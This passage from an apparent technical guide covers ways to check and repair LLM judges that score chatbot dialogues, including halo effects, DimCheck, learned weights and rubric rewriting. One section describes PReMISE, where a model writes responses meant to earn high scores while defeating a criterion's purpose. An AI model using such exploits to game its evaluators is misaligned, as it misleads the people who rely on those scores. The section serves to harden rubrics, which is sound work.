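The low figures for empathy are partly due to a lack of variation in the scores. On the dialogues that GPT-5-Nano wrote, the two judges' empathy scores averaged 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5, and the experts also gave some models' dialogues nearly perfect scores. The low figures for adherence are harder to explain this way. The experts agreed well with each other on adherence (κ = 0.79), so they evidently saw differences between dialogues that the judges mostly missed.

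Other dialogue studies are more encouraging. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants, a judge's agreement with people on 360 dialogues was κ = 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge with people on emotional-support dialogues and found κ = 0.57 for one system but only 0.19 for another, even though the judge and the people gave the second system exactly the same score 86.7% of the time. Nearly all of the second system's dialogues had high ratings, which left little variation for κ to measure, so developers should report exact agreement as well.

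### The case for running the check anyway

The internal check needs no human labels. If a judge fails it, meaning its overall scores have little to do with its own sub-scores, the developer knows to look for the causes of scatter described earlier. Developers couldn't see this problem from a table of chatbot rankings without a measure such as the schematic adherence of Feuer and colleagues.

Passing the check is weaker evidence about a judge's quality than failing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all judges are good enough for a developer's purpose, and that 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones pass. A pass then raises the chance that a judge is good from 50% to only 56%, while a failure lowers it to 25%. The result will be similar whenever bad judges pass easily, as a judge that rewards length does.

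Revising a rubric until the numbers look better is also risky. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) found that natural-looking edits to a rubric could pass standard validation and still reduce a judge's accuracy on the material it was meant for by up to 27.9%. Perturbation tests can miss problems too. Hassell and colleagues warn that "label-free audits cannot certify that a stable verdict is valid".

Human ratings are therefore hard to avoid, but a modest set may be manageable. One person could rate the 120 DSTC12 test conversations in under six hours at the annotators' median speed in the study of 400 student conversations. Few teams would repeat the ratings after every small change to a prompt, and that is when the internal check saves the most work.

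## What should be changed when the check fails?

A repair works only if it matches the cause. If two sub-scores are nearly identical because their definitions are nearly identical, asking for them in separate calls costs more and changes little. If they overlap because of a halo effect in the judge's scoring, merging them loses a useful distinction.

| What the check finds | Likely cause | Repair | Evidence for the repair |
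|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical sub-scores with distinct definitions | Halo | Separate calls, or edits to the judge's reasoning | Clear effect in one test on essays, small or mixed effects on dialogues |
| Near-identical sub-scores with overlapping definitions | The rubric | Merge or rewrite the dimensions | Suggestive results from a school writing test |
| An overall score that doesn't follow the sub-scores | Hidden criteria or careless scoring | Calculate the aggregate | Mixed |
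| Weights that differ from people's | The judge's priorities | Learn the weights from human ratings | Gains on help-desk dialogues and on single answers |
| Scores that a bad response can easily earn | Vague criteria | Describe what the judge should look for | Fewer successful exploits, but no gain in accuracy |

### Asking for each score separately

The clearest result comes from the essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which six cheaper judges scored the five competencies of the same essays in one response and then in five separate ones. Scoring them separately lowered the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The result needs repeating, because this test was added after the planned analyses and covered only about 125 essays per judge.

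The judges in the audit gave scores without writing any reasoning first. Li and Chaturvedi studied judges that first write an analysis and found a less consistent benefit. The table shows their measure of halo, CorrGap, which is higher when a judge is less accurate on texts of uneven quality. The four tasks are news summaries, dialogue replies, stories and summaries of reviews.

| Judge | Material | Separate scoring | All dimensions together | Separate, told to ignore other dimensions | Separate, with DimCheck |
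|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Four tasks | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.164 |
| | Dialogue only | 0.131 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Four tasks | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| | Dialogue only | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-32B | Four tasks | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| | Dialogue only | 0.101 | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.085 |

Across the four tasks, scoring all dimensions together was worse for Llama and Qwen but slightly better for Gemma. On dialogue, it was worse for all three models. With only 360 replies, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance, but Qwen's rise from 0.101 to 0.172 is less likely to be.

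The easiest fix is to tell the judge to ignore the other dimensions, but this didn't work reliably. CorrGap rose slightly on dialogue for every judge. Qwen's average CorrGap fell a little, but its average correlation with human ratings also fell, from 0.41 to 0.38.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call probably doesn't change accuracy much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran its LLM judges with separate calls and with a single combined call on nine sets of material, four of them from dialogues, and reached the same main conclusions either way. Separate calls also raised the cost by much less than the number of criteria would suggest.

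Separate calls change the scores, although the chatbots' ranking stayed largely the same when Feuer and colleagues tried them. A developer who switches to separate calls therefore has to rescore the older chatbots before comparing them with new ones. If the developer only wants a ranking, the switch may not be worth making.

### Editing the judge's reasoning

DimCheck, which Li and Chaturvedi designed, tries to remove halo from the written analysis before it can affect the score. For each target dimension, it works like this:

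1. The judge writes an analysis of the text for the target dimension and gives a score.
2. The same model receives the analysis and one of the other dimensions. It deletes any remark that concerns the other dimension but not the target.
3. It repeats this for each remaining dimension, starting from the edited analysis. If an edit would delete the whole analysis, DimCheck discards that edit.
4. If the analysis has changed, the judge reads the text and the edited analysis and gives a new score. Otherwise the first score stands.

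In one example, a judge assessed the relevance of a news summary about the soccer club Chelsea. Its analysis included the criticism that the summary confused two clubs, which is an error in factual consistency rather than relevance. DimCheck deleted that criticism and kept the remarks about missing details.

DimCheck seems to identify unrelated remarks correctly. Li and Chaturvedi showed people 60 pairs of analyses, and in each pair DimCheck had flagged one analysis as containing unrelated material. The majority agreed with DimCheck in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Removing all unrelated remarks in one pass worked slightly worse than removing them one dimension at a time (average CorrGap of 0.158 versus 0.148).

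The gains are modest, though. Across the four tasks, CorrGap fell by about 0.02 for each judge, and on dialogue it fell by 0.006 to 0.016. The number of dialogue dimensions with a significant gap didn't change for any judge, and the judges' agreement with people barely changed. Editing the analysis can't remove a general impression that the analysis doesn't state.

DimCheck also requires many more model calls. With nine sub-scores, it needs up to ten calls for each one (the first judgment, eight edits and a new score), or up to 90 calls per dialogue instead of nine. Li and Chaturvedi trained smaller models to do the editing in one step, which came close to the full method on news summaries. Most developers should probably try separate calls first and consider DimCheck only if the sub-scores matter a great deal.

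### Calculating the aggregate instead of asking for it

If the judge's overall score is only weakly related to its sub-scores, the developer can stop asking for it and calculate one from the sub-scores instead. *VegaChat* (Hostnik, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) does this for charts. A model compares a generated chart with a reference chart and gives 0, 1 or 2 points on dimensions such as data encoding and appearance. A program then adds the points using weights that the researchers chose themselves. The calculated score correlated at 0.71 with human judgments, which is good, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model's own overall score would have been worse.

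A formula also makes any gate explicit. For example:

aggregate = 1 if safety ≤ 2, otherwise Σ wᵢxᵢ

With equal weights, a dialogue that scores 5 for relevance, 5 for empathy and 2 for safety would average 4, but the gate reduces the aggregate score to 1. The program should also store the original sub-scores so that the gate doesn't distort their correlations.

A gate greatly magnifies the effect of small scoring errors. If a judge gives that dialogue a 2 for safety in 30% of runs and a 3 in the rest, its aggregate jumps between 1 and 4.33. Taking the majority of three independent runs only lowers the chance of triggering the gate from 30% to 22%, so it makes more sense for a person to read the dialogues on which the runs disagree.

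The main objection to a composite is that it discards whatever the judge noticed beyond the rubric. In DSTC12, the baseline judge's overall score agreed with the students better than most of its sub-scores did, so a composite of those sub-scores would probably have been worse. On the Amazon reviews described earlier, the composite was much better. A developer with some human ratings can calculate both scores and keep whichever agrees better with people on new dialogues.

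Scoring each criterion first doesn't reliably improve a judge's verdict either. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges compare pairs of chatbot responses using seven sets of criteria. Each judge gave its verdict either straight after reading the criteria or after scoring every criterion. Scoring first raised agreement with people in 11 of the 21 combinations of judge and criteria and lowered it in nine, with changes from −1.9 to +2.7 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the largest judge, it lowered agreement in five of seven combinations. The study didn't test calculating the verdict from the sub-scores with a formula, but its results suggest that sub-scores are more useful for diagnosis than for accuracy.

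### Choosing what to break down

Another way to make a judge more systematic is atomic decomposition, which means listing small claims and checking them one by one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested when this helps. The judges compared each answer with a reference and labeled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table shows their accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Half of the answers being judged were complete, and the rest covered only about half of the reference.

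| What the judge had to list | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (a holistic rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Claims in both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Listing the answer's claims did worst because the list doesn't include what the answer left out, so a judge can confirm every claim in an incomplete answer and call it fully supported. But on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers repeat common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for every judge.

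These results depend on how strictly the labels treat omissions. Zhang relabeled 60 of the answers from the three datasets by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Under those labels, listing the answer's claims did slightly better than the other methods, and listing the reference's claims did worst. The methods differed by only a few answers, and one person did the labeling.

The principle should also apply to dialogue, although none of this material was dialogue. To judge whether a chatbot addressed everything the user wanted, the judge should list the user's requests and look for a response to each. To judge accuracy, it should list the chatbot's claims.

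Decomposition can also make dialogue scoring worse. When Li and Chaturvedi replaced each dimension with a set of yes-or-no questions, all three judges agreed less with people on dialogue replies and had a higher CorrGap.

### Learning the weights from people

A judge may produce usable sub-scores but combine them differently from the people whose opinions matter. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) learns the combination from human ratings of conversations about Microsoft's Azure software. Its rubric has eight questions on qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answers each question in a separate call, and the method records the probability of every possible answer.

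A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular person would rate the dialogue. Its first layer is:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

Here x is the list of probabilities, W₁ contains weights that apply to everyone, and W₁ᵃ contains adjustments for person a. The function σ lets the network represent curves as well as straight lines. After a second layer of the same kind, the network gives a probability for each rating, and the prediction is the average of the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the predicted satisfaction is 2.9.

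Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 dialogues in which a language model played the user. They then tested it on 223 conversations in which a person talked to the chatbot and rated the result.

| How satisfaction was predicted | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating from training, every time | 0.82 | – |
| The language model's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
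| The network, using only the overall question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| The network, using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the person's own answers to the other eight | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The model's own overall score was less accurate than always predicting the average. Using all nine questions roughly halved the error. Leaving out the overall question raised the error from 0.42 to 0.55, so a calculated aggregate can usefully include the judge's general opinion.

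However, the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. Hashemi and colleagues say the network explains about three quarters of the variance in people's ratings, which would require a correlation of about 0.87, but the correlation on the artificial dialogues was 0.40. If that correlation was calculated across all the ratings together, the error could be no lower than 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.75, but the reported error is 0.40. Perhaps the correlations were calculated separately for each person, in which case learning who rates generously and who rates strictly would reduce the error without raising the correlation. The correlation is the safer guide for ranking dialogues.

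Using people's own answers to the eight questions raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.72 (last row of the table). Better weights can't make up for inaccurate sub-scores. For redundancy, for example, the language model's answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's.

The network predicts redundancy better, with a correlation of 0.28, when it also uses the answers to the other questions. But its redundancy score then depends on qualities such as naturalness, which builds overlap into the sub-scores. The original sub-scores are therefore better for diagnosis.

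A network that adjusts for each rater also needs several ratings from each one. For a dataset the size of DSTC12, ordinary regression on the judge's nine sub-scores is more realistic. You can then check on the test conversations whether the new weights beat equal ones.

Human ratings can also correct a judge that is too strict or too generous. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, adding a constant based on 30 human-scored essays cut the judges' average error from 191 points to 162 on a 1,000-point scale. Using 100 essays lowered it only to 160. Adding a constant doesn't change any correlation, so it can't fix a failed rubric check.

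The correction also stops working when the judge changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. The audit estimates that scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five version changes it studied at least 86% of the time.

### Testing and rewriting vague criteria

A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that states a 60-day return window when the store allows 30. Roy and colleagues use this example to argue that developers should test a rubric as they would a measuring instrument. Their method, PReMISE, has three language models vote on whether each criterion passes five tests. The examples of failure here are invented.

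| Test | What it asks | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Does it measure one behavior? | "Accurate and polite" |
| Internal consistency | Are the scoring conditions free of contradictions? | A 4 requires a brief reply, and a 5 requires every detail |
| Observability | Can the judge assess it from the material provided? | "The user later solved the problem" |
| Operationalizability | Are the conditions for high and low scores concrete? | "Shows excellent empathy" |
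| Scope | Is it clear when the criterion applies? | "Handles emotions well", in a chat about train times |

A criterion can pass all five and still be easy to exploit. PReMISE therefore has one model write responses that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response is an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

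To lower the fool rate, a language model proposes a few fixed kinds of edits to the criterion: specifying when it applies, listing things the judge must not reward, capping the score after a certain fault, splitting the criterion, or replacing an abstract word with something observable. PReMISE accepts an edit only if the fool rate falls on separate development data and agreement between judges stays above a set limit.

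These edits reduced the average fool rate, the share of attacks that worked, from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance. Without the limit on agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and α to 0.488. People confirmed only 72.7% of a sample of the exploits reported by the model that identified them.

Editing the criteria to make them harder to exploit didn't help judges predict which response people preferred. Accuracy was 65.0% before the edits and 64.9% after. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised accuracy to 68.6%, but those criteria passed fewer of the five tests on average, 3.8 instead of 4.2. Developers should therefore decide what a repair is meant to improve before measuring whether it worked.

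### An illustration: skill and talent

This example uses the DSTC12 rubric, but the scores and the new wording are invented. A judge scores 120 dialogues twice, giving all its scores for a dialogue in one response each time. Skill and talent scores from the same response correlate at 0.95, and their variance inflation factors are above 10.

The developer first checks whether the overlap comes from putting both scores in the same response. Skill scores from the first run correlate at 0.84 with talent scores from the second. Both scores have a reliability of 0.85, so the correlation corrected for random error is 0.84/0.85 = 0.99. Separate calls give almost the same result, which suggests that the rubric causes the overlap.

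Under the test in PReMISE, a developer should combine two criteria only when a high score on either one rules out a low score on the other. Skill and talent both require accurate and relevant information, so they should be merged. Capability should stay separate, because a chatbot could deal patiently with a confused user and still give wrong answers.

The merged dimension would still fail the atomicity test, because it covers both accuracy and relevance, and relevance already has its own score. The developer therefore limits it to accuracy:

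| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | No factual errors or bad advice |
| 3 | An error that doesn't affect the user's main request |
| 1 | An error that affects the user's main request |
| Not applicable | The chatbot makes no factual claims and gives no advice |

The prompt also includes an instruction for the judge not to lower this score for repetition, coldness or going off topic. This may not work, so the developer will have to test it.

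Merging skill and talent into a single accuracy score also changes the composite. Together, the two sub-scores had 22% of the weight in a plain average of nine. Accuracy would have only 12.5% in an average of eight, so the developer has to decide whether to raise its weight.

On new dialogues, the variance inflation factor for accuracy is 2.1. The R² for predicting the overall score falls from 0.71 to 0.70. This drop doesn't matter, because the old rubric counted the same information twice. The developer then inserts a wrong fact into 40 dialogues. Accuracy falls by 1.9 points and relevance by only 0.1, so the judge now scores the two separately.

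The last step is to compare the new scores with human ratings. The DSTC12 students rated skill and talent, not accuracy, so this requires new ratings. These matter because the baseline judge's skill and talent scores had no clear relation to the students' ratings in the competition, and a tidier rubric won't necessarily do better.

### When to drop the aggregate

Sometimes it is better to report the sub-dimension scores without combining them. Suppose chatbot A averages 4.5 for accuracy and 3.0 for empathy, while chatbot B averages 3.8 and 4.2. If accuracy has weight w and empathy has weight 1 − w, A wins when 0.7w > 1.2(1 − w), which means when w is above about 0.63. A company building a tax assistant may be sure that accuracy deserves more weight than that. But if the developer can't justify a weight on either side of 0.63, the choice of winner is arbitrary, and reporting only the aggregate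 hides this.

Li and Chaturvedi point out that an aggregate score can hide whether a text needs better facts or better writing. The developer should drop an aggregate score that doesn't track the outcome users care about, such as task success in ToolTurns.

A profile is useful only if its sub-scores measure different things. If separate calls and a rewritten rubric still leave them nearly identical, the developer should report a single score for general quality instead. Publishing nine nearly identical scores would suggest more detail than the judge can provide.
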